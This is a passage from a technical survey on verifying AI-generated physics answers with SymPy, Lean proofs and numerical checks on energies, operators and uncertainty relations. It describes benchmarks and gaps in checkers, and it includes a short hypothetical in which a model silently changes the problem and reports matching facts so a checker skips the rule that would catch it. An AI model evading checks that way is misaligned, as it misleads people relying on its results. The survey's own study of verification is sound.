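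The SymPy component had passed all 42 of Yin's own tests. Yin attributes the losses mainly to how the language model split up the problems. If the model sends SymPy the wrong subproblem, a correct solution to it passes the check and contributes to a wrong final answer. This resembles starting from a wrong equation, except that the system introduced the error by making the model divide a problem it could already solve whole.

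Some wrong final answers also passed the check. In one problem, the model had to find every value of a for which the maximum of a function was 3. The correct values were 0 and 2, but the model gave only 2. The check substituted 2 into the condition, which confirmed that 2 was correct but could not show that 0 was missing. Using SymPy to solve for all the values and comparing them with the model's answer would have caught the error. In one run on the 20 problems, three wrong answers passed because the check tried only a sample of values, which left out the ones that mattered.

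The system did catch some errors. It found that the model had given 16m + 12 where the correct expression was 8m − 4, and the model corrected this on the next attempt. It also caught a tampered final answer, which gave the range of a parameter as −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. Checking the individual steps could not reveal this error because it appeared only in the combined answer. The system found it by checking the final range against the original problem, then restored the correct range.

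A system can correct these errors and still score lower if it introduces more errors than it corrects. Yin's test also left no room for improvement, because the model on its own already solved all 20 problems. Yin acknowledges this and notes that the study doesn't report how often the checks raised false alarms. The claim that the ability to report errors is worth the lost accuracy remains a hypothesis.

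Gao and colleagues' test differed in both respects. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved an average of 3.2 of the 11 research problems per attempt, but its 50 attempts included a correct solution to seven of them, so choosing better among the attempts could add nearly four problems. Their checker read the solutions after the model had finished and affected only which one the program selected. Yin's system and Chung and colleagues' instruction to verify each step both changed how the model worked, and in both cases the results usually got worse.

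## Proving a derivation in a proof assistant

SymPy simplifies x/x to 1, although the division has no meaning at x = 0. A *proof assistant* is software such as Lean that accepts a statement only if it can verify every logical step from the stated assumptions. Lean accepts x/x = 1 only if the assumptions rule out x = 0. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so at x = 0 the claim would be 0 = 1.

Integrals need a similar condition. In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, the rule for splitting the integral of a sum requires a proof that both parts converge. This is necessary because Mathlib gives the value zero to any integral that does not converge. For example, the constant function 1 and the function e^(−x²) − 1 add up to e^(−x²), whose integral over the whole line is √π. Neither function has a convergent integral over the line, so Mathlib gives both integrals the value zero, and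 splitting the integral without the condition would lead to √π = 0.

A small program called the *kernel* checks each step of a proof, so the language model that writes the proof doesn't have to be reliable. Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, describes Lean's kernel as a few thousand lines of code that people can audit once and then trust. Kernels can still have bugs, and Lean's developers published an account of one in August 2026.

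A Lean proof covers every value the assumptions allow, while a test at random points checks only some of them. If an attempt at a proof fails, the statement may be false, or the proof may just be hard to find. Showing that the statement is false requires proving its negation, usually with a counterexample.

### The energy of a particle in a box

Suppose a model reports that a particle in a box can have zero energy, which would mean it is at rest. A Lean user could rule this out by proving that every energy level E is positive. The theorem must assume a box with walls at 0 and L, a positive mass m, and a wavefunction ψ that satisfies −(ħ²/2m)ψ″ = Eψ between the walls, where ψ″ is the second derivative. It must also assume that ψ is zero at both walls and nonzero somewhere between them, and these two conditions are easy to forget.

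Without the condition at the walls, a constant function satisfies the equation with E = 0. The function e^(x/L) satisfies it with a negative energy, −ħ²/(2mL²).

Without the other condition, ψ can be zero everywhere. The equation then becomes 0 = E × 0, which is true for any E, including −5 joules. This makes the theorem false, so no proof of it can pass the kernel. Physicists rarely write this condition down because a wavefunction with a total probability of 1 can't be zero everywhere. The condition's wording also matters in Lean, because if it says only that ψ is nonzero somewhere on the line, a function that is zero inside the box and nonzero outside it still allows any energy.

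Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a similar example. It states Fermat's Last Theorem as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but no proof of it can pass.

Contradictory assumptions cause the opposite problem. If a user mistakenly wrote that ψ is both 0 and 1 at the left wall, no function could satisfy the assumptions. Lean would then accept a proof that E is positive and another that E is negative. One safeguard is to prove that some function satisfies all the assumptions, as sin(πx/L) does for the correct theorem.

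### Physics libraries and a benchmark

Proofs about physics need definitions that Mathlib doesn't contain. The largest physics library in Lean is Physlib, an open-source community project, according to *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026). It began as HepLean, became PhysLean, and took its present name when it merged with a library for quantum information. Its contributors choose a starting point, as physicists do when they write papers, and prove what follows from it, rather than trying to derive all of physics from one set of axioms. Later work can derive that starting point from something more fundamental.

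*Lean4Physics* (2025) introduced the Lean4PHYS framework, which has a separate library with a confusingly similar name, PhysLib. The library is built on a system of units in which a length divided by a time has the type of a speed. The framework also includes LeanPhysBench, a benchmark of 200 theorems from university textbooks and competition problems. A problem in Lean has to be a statement to prove, so the researchers rewrote "find the answer" as "prove that the answer is ...". They included the relevant physical laws as assumptions.

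In one college problem, an object's position after t seconds is 3t² − 2t metres. The model must prove that the acceleration is 6 m/s² and the initial velocity is −2 m/s. The assumptions include the formula for position under constant acceleration, at²/2 + v₀t, so the proof shows that the numbers follow from the formula but doesn't test whether the formula fits the motion.

The researchers gave eight models 16 attempts at each theorem, with and without PhysLib in the prompt. The table shows how many theorems the five best models proved.

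| Model | All 200, with PhysLib | All 200, without | 34 hardest, with PhysLib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81 | 17 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 32 | 25 | 4 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 28 | 22 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 5 | 1 |

The library raised the average score by 11.88 percentage points, but more than two thirds of the gain came from Gemini and Claude. Without it, the models had to write proofs about units whose definitions they couldn't see, so part of the gain probably came from seeing the definitions. The DeepSeek and Goedel models, trained to write Lean proofs in mathematics, gained little from the library. They did best on the hardest problems, but only by two or three theorems out of 34, which is weak evidence.

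These scores are for models from 2025. By November 2026, Anthropic had generated a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

One expert wrote each LeanPhysBench theorem and at least two others checked it, yet one of the two printed examples lacks a necessary condition. Its equations describe an object moving at speed v in a horizontal circle inside a spherical bowl of radius R. They divide by the radius of the circle, R sin θ. The theorem requires sin θ to be nonzero but allows R to be zero. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so if R is 0, every term divided by the circle's radius is zero. All the assumptions then hold for an angle θ of 45 degrees, a friction coefficient of 1 and a speed of 1 m/s. But the conclusion becomes v² = 0, which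 contradicts that speed, so the theorem as printed is false and no model could prove it. Requiring R to be positive fixes it.

### An error in a published theorem

Formalizing a result, which means translating it into a language such as Lean, can also expose mistakes in published physics. Tooby-Smith set out to add a standard result to Physlib and found that the main theorem in its source was wrong. The source is a widely cited 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel on the two-Higgs-doublet model, which extends the Standard Model of particle physics with a second set of Higgs fields. The paper gives a condition for the model's potential energy to be stable, meaning that it has a lower limit.

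The potential can be written as V = K₀J₂ + K₀²J₄, where K₀ is a positive number that measures the overall size of the fields. J₂ and J₄ depend only on the fields' "direction", a vector k of length at most 1. The 2006 condition requires that in every direction, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This guarantees that V has a lower limit in each direction taken separately.

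Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ must then be zero, so J₂ is zero and the condition holds. For nearby directions with k₁ = cos s and k₂ = −sin s, where s is a small angle, the lowest value of V is about −100 at s = 0.1 and about −10,000 at s = 0.01. Each direction has its own minimum, but the minima fall without limit as s shrinks, so the potential is unstable. A program that tested directions one at a time would find a finite minimum in every one.

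Tooby-Smith proved the counterexample in Lean, along with a corrected condition that requires a single limit for all directions. The error affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and Tooby-Smith does not expect it to affect later research much. More worryingly, the paper was one of the first that anyone tried to formalize, and Tooby-Smith had chosen it partly because an error seemed unlikely. One paper is too small a sample to show how common such errors are.

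### Starting from physical postulates

Many accepted results in physics have no rigorous proof to formalize, but some can still be built from the ground up. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) constructed a quantum field theory of non-interacting particles and proved in Lean that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. Doing the same for theories with interactions is much harder.

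Douglas formalized the argument physicists already trust for the Seiberg–Witten solution, which uses the geometry of a family of curves to describe the low-energy behaviour of a theory related to the one for the strong nuclear force. He wrote the physical reasoning as eight postulates, H0 to H7, and proved in Lean that they determine the solution of the simplest version uniquely, up to equivalent descriptions. The proof also assumes five classical theorems of mathematics. A Lean command prints the mathematical axioms behind any theorem, and the physical postulates appear as conditions in the theorem's statement, so a reader can see everything the result depends on without reading the whole proof.

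Douglas argues that AI-generated physics needs this because its typical error is a "hallucinated assumption", and software can already catch wrong algebra. Douglas gives no error counts to support the claim about typical errors. In TPBench, Chung and colleagues often saw 2025 models drop signs and factors of i, so the claim fits more recent models better than the ones they tested.

An assumption written in Lean can still have no content. In one postulate, Douglas set a certain correction to the theory equal to a series of terms, the first of which is a coefficient times Λ⁴, where Λ is the theory's energy scale. But any correction can be written this way, by dividing it by Λ⁴ and calling the result the coefficient. The postulate was therefore true but had no content, and the kernel accepted it. Douglas fixed it by specifying how each coefficient must change when the fields are rescaled.

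Numerical tests also missed some of these faults. One proposed set of axioms passed 62 tests at 40-digit precision, but a language model that Douglas used as a critical reviewer then found three gaps in the statements, including a missing description of what happens at a boundary.

A false postulate can be stated as precisely as a true one. Suppose a spacecraft moves at 0.6 times the speed of light and launches a probe forward at the same speed relative to itself. If a user assumes that velocities simply add, Lean will accept a proof that the probe moves at 1.2 times the speed of light, because every step follows from the assumptions. The relativistic formula gives (0.6 + 0.6)/(1 + 0.6 × 0.6), or about 0.88 times the speed of light. A physics check with the rule that no object travels faster than light would reject the answer of 1.2, but Lean's kernel has no such rule unless someone adds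 it as an assumption.

The kernel also can't detect modeling drift, so it would accept a valid proof about the first section's ball even if the proof wrongly assumed that the ball starts at ground level.

Yu (2026), in *DUALITYCERT*, doubts that the methods of mathematics transfer directly to quantum field theory. Many central results in that field do not follow from a fixed set of axioms, and physicists judge proposals by whether they pass consistency checks. Douglas's approach partly addresses this problem by turning the accepted reasoning into axioms, but physicists still have to decide whether to believe those axioms.

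### Whether the theorem is the intended one

In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) discussed this longstanding problem the following week. Yang–Mills theories underlie the modern description of the strong nuclear force. Proving that the quantum version exists requires constructing a mathematical object with all the properties physicists expect of it.

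OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross and including Douglas. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in a November 3 statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking that the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

By November 25 they had found that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The kernel could not have detected this weakness, because a theorem can have a valid proof even if it establishes less than its title claims. For example, "some quantum field theory satisfies the standard axioms" is true, but the theory of non-interacting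 particles is enough to prove it.

The mismatch can be much larger. OpenAI also released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code, according to Xena. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

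The statement is quick to read unless it depends on new definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

A theorem's meaning can also change after someone has checked it. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes connecting two large Lean libraries to prove a famous conjecture about symmetry. After an update to a definition, all the code can still compile even though a theorem no longer expresses the intended mathematics. Guu calls the accumulation of results with unchecked meanings "semantic debt" and argues that expert communities have to keep reviewing the definitions as the libraries grow.

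## Checking energies, wavefunctions and the uncertainty principle

A Lean proof can rule out a particle at rest in a box, but only after someone has stated the theorem with all its conditions. A short program can reject the same answer by testing the energy and wavefunction in the model's output. These tests are easy to write for a box, but they can reject correct answers for other systems, because some quantum particles have zero energy.

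### A particle in a box with zero energy

Take the box from the Lean example, with walls at 0 and L and the equation −(ħ²/2m)ψ″ = Eψ between them. For positive energies the solutions combine sin(kx) and cos(kx), with E = ħ²k²/(2m). The wavefunction must be zero at the left wall, which rules out the cosine. It must also be zero at the right wall, so sin(kL) = 0 and k = nπ/L for a whole number n. This gives the energy levels

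Eₙ = n²π²ħ²/(2mL²).

*Self-adjoint extensions of operators and the teaching of quantum mechanics* (Bonneau, Faraut and Valent, 1999) specifies that n is strictly positive. A model could easily drop that condition, because the energy levels of a harmonic oscillator, (n + ½)ħω, start at n = 0.

With n = 0, the formula gives E = 0 and the wavefunction becomes sin(0), which is zero everywhere. Both sides of the equation and the values at the walls are then zero, so the answer passes an algebra check. But the total probability of finding the particle is also zero, and no rescaling can bring it to 1, so the answer describes an empty box. Solving the equation separately for E = 0 confirms that there is no other solution. The equation becomes ψ″ = 0, whose solutions are straight lines, and the only straight line that is zero at both walls is zero everywhere.

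A program should normalize the wavefunction before testing the energy, because otherwise the zero function would pass the energy test with any energy. The program also needs to test that C, the integral of |ψ|², is positive and finite. Without this test, dividing the zero function by √C gives 0/0, which most numerical software stores as "not a number". The comparison "error > tolerance" then returns false, and the program accepts the answer.

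A normalization check doesn't catch every zero-energy claim. The constant function from the Lean example, scaled to 1/√L, has a total probability of 1 in the box and fails only the requirement that the wavefunction be zero at the walls. The program should test that requirement before it checks the energy.

### A lower limit on the energy

Many answers consist of an energy alone, with no wavefunction to normalize. The uncertainty principle still gives a limit that the program can test.

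The particle is never more than L/2 from the center of the box, so its average squared distance from the center is at most L²/4. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean position, which is never larger than the average squared distance from any other point. The standard deviation of position, Δx, is therefore at most L/2. Since ΔxΔp must be at least ħ/2, the standard deviation of momentum, Δp, is at least ħ/L. The average of p² is at least Δp², so the kinetic energy, p²/(2m), averages at least

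ħ²/(2mL²).

For an electron in a box 1 nm wide, this limit is 0.038 eV. The exact ground-state (lowest) energy is π² times larger, 0.376 eV. The program rejects a claimed energy of 0 eV without solving the equation, but it accepts 0.1 eV, which is also wrong.

The limit is loose because a standard deviation of L/2 would require the particle to be at the walls, half the time at each, and the wavefunction is zero there. If the model also supplies the correct wavefunction, the program can calculate the actual standard deviation, which is 0.181L. The same argument gives a minimum of 0.29 eV, so the program rejects 0.1 eV.

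### Catching a wrong energy above the limit

If there is a wavefunction, the program can also test the energy equation directly. Applying H to the normalized function √(2/L) sin(πx/L) multiplies it by 0.376 eV. If the model's answer is 0.1 eV, the size of Hψ − Eψ, called the *residual*, is 0.276 eV when it should be zero. Vehale and Goel (2026), in *CERTIFY-ED*, store the residual and normalization error of every level in a certificate, a record that a result passed certain tests. To test their software, they swapped the wavefunctions of two levels with different energies, and the residuals revealed the swap.

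A residual of zero shows that the energy is a level of the system, but it may be the wrong level. The function sin(2πx/L) with an energy of 1.504 eV has a residual of zero, yet it is the wrong answer to a question about the ground state.

When the model gives only an energy, the program can solve the Schrödinger equation numerically. It divides the box into equal intervals of width h and replaces the second derivative at each interior point with

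[ψ(x + h) − 2ψ(x) + ψ(x − h)]/h².

This turns H into a matrix. Four intervals give three interior points, since ψ is zero at the walls. For the 1 nm box, the matrix has 1.219 eV on the diagonal, −0.610 eV next to it, and zeros elsewhere. Its lowest eigenvalue, 0.357 eV, is already accurate enough to rule out 0.1 eV. Ten intervals give 0.373 eV and a hundred give 0.376 eV.

The program should keep refining the grid until the answer stops changing. Deng, Wang and colleagues include such a convergence test in their system for checking simulation code written by language models (*Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations*, 2026). Vehale and Goel also guard against faulty solvers by calculating the energy levels with three routines and comparing the results.

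Neither precaution helps if the program solves the wrong problem. A model might take 1 nm as the distance from the center to a wall, which makes the box 2 nm wide. It would then calculate a ground-state energy of 0.094 eV and report roughly 0.1 eV. A checker that misread the width the same way would agree, no matter how fine its grid was or how many solvers it used.

### Testing position and momentum together

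The limit for the box comes from the more general *Robertson inequality*. For two observables A and B, the product ΔAΔB is at least half the magnitude of the average of AB − BA. For position and momentum, AB − BA is iħ, so the inequality becomes ΔxΔp ≥ ħ/2.

Suppose a model's output includes a harmonic oscillator state with Δx² = ħ/(4mω) and Δp² = mħω/2. Each value has the right units and looks plausible by itself. Their product is ħ²/8, so ΔxΔp ≈ 0.354ħ. This is below the minimum of 0.5ħ, so no state can have both values. The ground state has Δx² = ħ/(2mω), so a lost factor of 2 would explain the error.

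The same error in the other direction would pass the uncertainty check. If the model gave Δx² = ħ/(mω), twice the true value, ΔxΔp would be 0.707ħ, which is above the minimum of ħ/2. A state with these values can exist, but it isn't the ground state. The check can show that a pair of values is impossible, but not that the pair belongs to the state in question.

The check also needs a small tolerance, because the correct ground state has a product of exactly ħ/2, which a computer may calculate as 0.4999999999ħ.

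### Hermitian operators and density matrices

Every operator that represents a measurable quantity must be Hermitian. A Hermitian matrix equals its *conjugate transpose*, the matrix with its rows and columns swapped and the signs of its imaginary parts reversed. Testing this takes one line of code. Vehale and Goel test each Hamiltonian this way and flag differences of 10⁻¹⁴ or more. A relative tolerance would be safer here too, because rounding alone can cause differences of about 10⁻¹³ in matrices with entries near 1,000.

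A Hermiticity test can catch errors in code that runs normally. Deng and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce a published calculation about electrons moving along two coupled chains of atoms. One of its scripts ran without an error message but defined the electrons' hops between sites incorrectly, which made the Hamiltonian non-Hermitian. Another script, written with access to the software manuals, used the wrong number of electrons. The test alone would miss that mistake, since a Hamiltonian can be Hermitian for any number of electrons.

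Checking for imaginary energies is a weaker test than comparing the matrix with its conjugate transpose. Suppose an electron can hop from site 2 to site 1, but the programmer forgot the return hop. The matrix then has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Both eigenvalues are zero, which is a real number, so checking the energies misses the mistake, while comparing the matrix with its conjugate transpose catches it.

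For operators that involve derivatives, the formula alone doesn't determine whether the operator represents a measurable quantity. In *Mathematical surprises and Dirac's formalism in quantum mechanics*, Gieres gives the example p̂x̂³ + x̂³p̂. Reversing the order of the factors in each term gives the same expression, so a symbolic test would classify it as Hermitian. Yet it has the imaginary eigenvalue −iħ, with a wavefunction whose total probability is 1. The usual argument that eigenvalues are real fails because this wavefunction lies outside the set of functions for which the operator is Hermitian. A complete definition of an operator includes both its formula and that set, called its *domain*. An operator whose domain matches that of its conjugate transpose is *self-adjoint*, and only self-adjoint operators represent measurable quantities.

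The Hermiticity rule also does not apply to some correct models. Physicists often describe a decaying particle with a deliberately non-Hermitian Hamiltonian, in which the imaginary part of the energy gives the decay rate. A program that rejected every complex energy would reject these calculations.

A *density matrix* describes a system for which one wavefunction isn't enough, for example when a source randomly emits particles in one of two states. Its diagonal entries are the probabilities of the basis states, so its trace must be 1. It must also be Hermitian and have no negative eigenvalues, because each eigenvalue is the probability of a possible measurement result. *Automated computation of spin-density matrices and quantum observables for collider physics* (2025) uses these three conditions and comparisons to published results to validate software that calculates the spins of particles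 produced in collisions.

A density matrix must be Hermitian, have trace 1 and have no negative eigenvalues. The matrix with rows (0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5) meets the first two conditions, and both diagonal entries are reasonable probabilities. But its eigenvalues are 1.1 and −0.1, so some measurement would have a 110% chance of one result and a −10% chance of the other.

A wrong density matrix can still satisfy all the conditions. Changing the 0.6 to 0 gives an even random mixture, while changing it to 0.5 gives a single definite state, so the checks would not catch a model that confused the two. The trace rule also does not always apply. Collider physicists often work with an unnormalized matrix whose trace gives the rate of the process, and they divide by the trace only when they need probabilities.

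### Estimates that fall below the ground state

For most systems nobody can write down the exact ground state, so physicists choose a trial wavefunction and adjust it until its average energy is as low as possible. By the *variational principle*, this average can't be lower than the exact ground-state energy, so a result below it contains an error.

In the 1 nm box, the trial function x(L − x), a parabola that is zero at both walls, has an average energy of 0.381 eV once normalized, 1.3% above the exact value. A tent-shaped function, which rises linearly from one wall to the center and falls linearly to the other, gives 0.457 eV.

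The rule can also catch a calculation that looks correct. For the tent, a program that integrates −(ħ²/2m)ψψ″ over each half of the box gets 0 eV, because the second derivative of a straight line is zero. This is below 0.376 eV, so it fails the variational check. The calculation left out the kink at the center, where the slope changes abruptly. Integrating (ħ²/2m)|ψ′|² instead gives the correct 0.457 eV.

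The kink itself is allowed. As *Level ordering in the linear E ⊗ e dynamic Jahn-Teller model* (2026) explains, the principle covers every normalized state with finite kinetic and potential energy, even if the state isn't smooth. It doesn't cover the constant function from earlier, because that function jumps to zero at the walls and so has infinite kinetic energy.

The energy's spread also gives a lower limit on the ground-state energy. *Quantum Correlations in Frustrated Three-Body Systems* (2026) uses the average energy as the upper limit and combines it with the variance to get the lower one. In a simple version of this method, some exact level must lie within one standard deviation of the average. The parabola has an average energy of 0.381 eV and a standard deviation of 0.170 eV, so there must be a level between 0.211 and 0.551 eV. If the second level is above 0.551 eV, the ground-state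 energy must be between 0.211 and 0.381 eV. This rules out the claimed 0.1 eV without an exact solution.

That standard deviation is easy to get wrong, as both Gieres and Bonneau and colleagues discuss. Calculating it requires the average of H². Applying H twice to the parabola involves its fourth derivative, which is zero, so the average of H² appears to be zero. Subtracting the square of the average energy then gives a negative variance, which is impossible. The mistake is applying H a second time. After H has acted once, the function is a constant that no longer vanishes at the walls, so it is outside the domain of H. Integrating |Hψ|² avoids the second application and gives the right answer. A rule that variances are never negative would catch the error, which an algebra check would miss because every derivative is correct.

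Many programs estimate the average energy from random samples, and chance can push a correct estimate slightly below the exact value. *Apparent Compression, Real Stability* (2026) describes a check, used while training neural networks to represent quantum states, that allows for this noise. The check flags an energy only if it is below the exact value by more than 0.5 or five times the estimated uncertainty, whichever is larger.

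The researchers added this check after one run recorded a "best" energy of −4.7 × 10⁷, far below the true ground-state energy. Two older checks, for non-finite values and sudden upward jumps, missed the error because the false energy was finite and the jump was downward. The program then restored the corrupted state four times because it had the lowest recorded energy, and finally stopped. A milder violation would have looked like successful training. An audit of 147 runs found no other violations.

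The rule applies only to averages over a trial state. Other standard methods can correctly give values below the ground-state energy. For a Hamiltonian with rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the exact lowest level is −0.207. Second-order perturbation theory, which treats the 0.5 as a small correction, gives −0.25. When the task is to find the second-order estimate, −0.25 is correct, and a variational check would wrongly flag it.

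An energy just above the exact value doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer is right. According to *Certification failure in variational-principle observables* (2026), an energy error of ε allows an error of up to about √(2εχ) in another quantity, where χ measures how strongly that quantity responds to a small disturbance. If ε is 0.000001 and χ is 2 in matching units, the other quantity can be wrong by about 0.002, or 2,000 times the energy error.

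### Correct states with zero energy

A general rule that no bound quantum particle can have zero energy would reject several correct results, though a programmer who has seen the box example might write one.

The simplest exception is a particle on a ring of circumference L. There are no walls, and the wavefunction only has to match up with itself after one trip around. The constant function 1/√L does this, with a total probability of 1 and an energy of exactly zero, so zero energy is correct here even though it was wrong for the box. For an electron on a ring with a circumference of 1 nm, the next level is at 1.504 eV. Crystal simulations often use the same matching condition, so this exception is common in practice.

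Even specifying a ring may not determine the lowest energy. Bonneau and colleagues also consider wavefunctions that pick up a fixed phase on each trip around the ring, which a magnetic field through the ring can cause for a charged particle. If the phase reverses the sign of the wavefunction, the lowest energy is π²ħ²/(2mL²), or 0.376 eV. This is the same as in the box, so 0 eV is again wrong.

Other exceptions arise because the zero of energy is arbitrary. In *Supersymmetry and Quantum Mechanics*, Cooper, Khare and Sukhatme (1994) subtract the ground-state energy from the box's Hamiltonian. The levels become n(n + 2)π²ħ²/(2mL²), so the ground state has n = 0 and E = 0. Its wavefunction is still √(2/L) sin(πx/L), and the particle's motion is unchanged.

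Cooper and colleagues make this shift because supersymmetric quantum mechanics, which pairs Hamiltonians with nearly identical levels, requires it. The paired Hamiltonians are A†A and AA†, where A is an operator and A† is its conjugate transpose. The average energy for A†A is the integral of |Aψ|², so it can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when Aψ = 0. If either Hamiltonian has a normalizable zero-energy state, the supersymmetry is *unbroken* and the ground-state energy must be zero, so a rule against zero-energy states would reject the defining feature of the theory.

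In supersymmetric quantum mechanics, checking whether the candidate ground state is normalizable shows whether the lowest energy is zero. The candidate depends on a function W(x), which also determines the potentials. In suitable units, W = x gives e^(−x²/2), which is normalizable, so the lowest energy is zero. But W = x² gives e^(−x³/3), which grows without limit toward negative x. The supersymmetry is then *broken*, and every energy is positive. *Recent Advances in Semiclassical Methods Inspired by Supersymmetric Quantum Mechanics* (2024) adds that the two paired Hamiltonians can't both have a zero-energy ground state, because one candidate wavefunction is the reciprocal of the other. A program could therefore reject an answer that gives both Hamiltonians zero ground-state energy.

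In three dimensions, a particle can be bound with exactly the energy it would need to escape. Physicists usually set the potential energy to zero far outside a well, so bound states normally have negative energies. But Daboul and Nieto, in *Quantum Bound States with Zero Binding Energy*, describe a spherical well of radius a and depth π²ħ²/(2ma²) that has a bound state at E = 0 when the particle has one unit of angular momentum (l = 1). For an electron and a radius of 1 nm, the depth is 0.376 eV.

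Outside the well, the wavefunction of this state falls off as 1/r². Its squared magnitude falls as 1/r⁴, while the area of a sphere grows as r², so the total probability outside is finite. Without angular momentum, the wavefunction falls only as 1/r. Every shell of equal thickness then contributes the same probability, so the total is infinite. Angular momentum prevents this by creating a barrier that keeps the particle from drifting away.

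A numerical check can also go wrong on this state. The particle is outside the well two thirds of the time, and about 6.7% of the probability is more than ten radii from the center. A program that normalized the exact wavefunction correctly but then integrated only to ten radii would get a total of 93% and might reject the wavefunction.

Normalizability doesn't prove that a state is bound, either. Daboul and Nieto also found normalizable zero-energy solutions for potentials that push the particle outward ever more strongly. A classical particle in such a potential would reach infinity in a finite time.

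Most of these false alarms disappear if the rule compares the energy with the lowest value of the potential. In the shifted box, the potential between the walls is −0.376 eV, so a total energy of zero leaves 0.376 eV of kinetic energy. The zero-energy state of the spherical well is also above that well's minimum potential of −0.376 eV. The ring is an exception because its lowest state has no kinetic energy.

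### Why the position–momentum inequality fails on a ring

The ring's ground state also violates ΔxΔp ≥ ħ/2. Its momentum is exactly zero, so Δp = 0. The particle is equally likely to be anywhere on the ring, so Δx is L/√12, or about 0.289L, and the product is zero. Bonneau and colleagues mistakenly print Δx as L/2, which doesn't affect the product. A check that only required Δx to be at most L/2 would miss this error.

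The inequality fails because of a step in its derivation. Gieres starts from a version that holds for any two observables and any state for which both standard deviations exist. For position and momentum, ΔxΔp is at least half the magnitude of

∫ (xψ)\*(p̂ψ) dx − ∫ (p̂ψ)\*(xψ) dx,

where the star reverses the sign of imaginary parts. Since p̂ is −iħ times the derivative, this equals −iħ times the integral of x multiplied by the derivative of |ψ|². Integrating by parts from 0 to L gives

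iħ(1 − L|ψ(L)|²).

In a box, ψ is zero at the wall, so the second term vanishes and the usual limit of ħ/2 remains. On an infinite line, the corresponding term vanishes for any state with finite standard deviations. On a ring, the point x = L is the same as x = 0, and the wavefunction doesn't have to be zero there. The limit becomes

ΔxΔp ≥ (ħ/2) |1 − L|ψ(0)|²|.

For the constant wavefunction, |ψ(0)|² is 1/L, so the right side is zero and the inequality holds. If the probability density at the starting point is half the average, the right side is ħ/4.

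The usual derivation omits this term by replacing x̂p̂ − p̂x̂ with iħ. That replacement requires applying p̂ to xψ, but on the ring xψ goes from zero to Lψ(L), so it jumps where the ends meet and is outside the domain of p̂. *Generalized uncertainty relations* (2015) treats angle and angular momentum, the same pair in different units, as a standard example of this difficulty.

The corrected inequality is mathematically sound, but Gieres warns that it isn't physically satisfactory, because Δx depends on which point on the ring is chosen as x = 0. Suppose a particle is found half the time at 0.01L and half the time at 0.99L. The standard deviation of its position is 0.49L, although the two places are only 0.02L apart around the ring. Moving x = 0 to the opposite side of the ring reduces the standard deviation to 0.01L without changing anything physical.

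### Rules that carry their scope

A program can avoid these false alarms by storing each rule with the conditions under which it holds. The following pseudocode does this for one particle in one dimension.

```
facts from the question:
    boundary ("walls", "ring" or "line"), L, m,
    lowest potential V_min

rule "normalization"
    scope: the question asks for a bound state
    test:  C is positive and finite; then divide psi by sqrt(C)

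rule "walls"
    scope: boundary is "walls"
    test:  psi = 0 at both walls

rule "minimum energy"
    scope: boundary is "walls"
    test:  E - V_min >= ħ²/(2mL²)

rule "uncertainty"
    scope: boundary is "walls" or "line"
    test:  Δx·Δp >= ħ/2

rule "uncertainty on a ring"
    scope: boundary is "ring"
    test:  Δx·Δp >= (ħ/2)·|1 - L·|psi(0)|²|

for each rule:
    if a fact or value it needs is missing:  "undecided"
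    else if the problem is outside its scope: "not applicable"
    else if the test fails beyond tolerance:  "reject"
    else:                                     "no violation found"
```

The program rejects 0 eV for the box under the minimum-energy rule, even if the model gives no wavefunction. That rule doesn't apply to the ring, and the constant wavefunction passes the other rules. The shifted box passes because the program subtracts V_min. The spherical well would need its own rules for three dimensions.

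The "undecided" verdict matters when a question mentions only "a particle confined to a length L", which could mean a box or a ring. *World Models in Words* (2026) checks how models describe physical events with a similar design, in which each test can return valid, invalid or abstain. Lu and colleagues want the model itself to recognize the standard boundary conditions for a box, or to ask which ones apply when the question is ambiguous.

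The facts that determine the scope should come from the question, and a person or a separate program should extract them. If the checker took them from the model's answer, modeling drift could disable the rule that would catch it. For example, a model that silently replaced the box with a ring would report 0 eV and list the boundary as a ring, so the checker would skip the minimum-energy rule and accept the answer.

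## Checking unitarity and other limits on probability

The total probability of finding a particle somewhere must stay at 1 unless something leaves the system. A program can use this rule to test answers that describe a change, such as the matrix for a step in a quantum computation or the share of a beam that a barrier reflects.

### Testing a matrix

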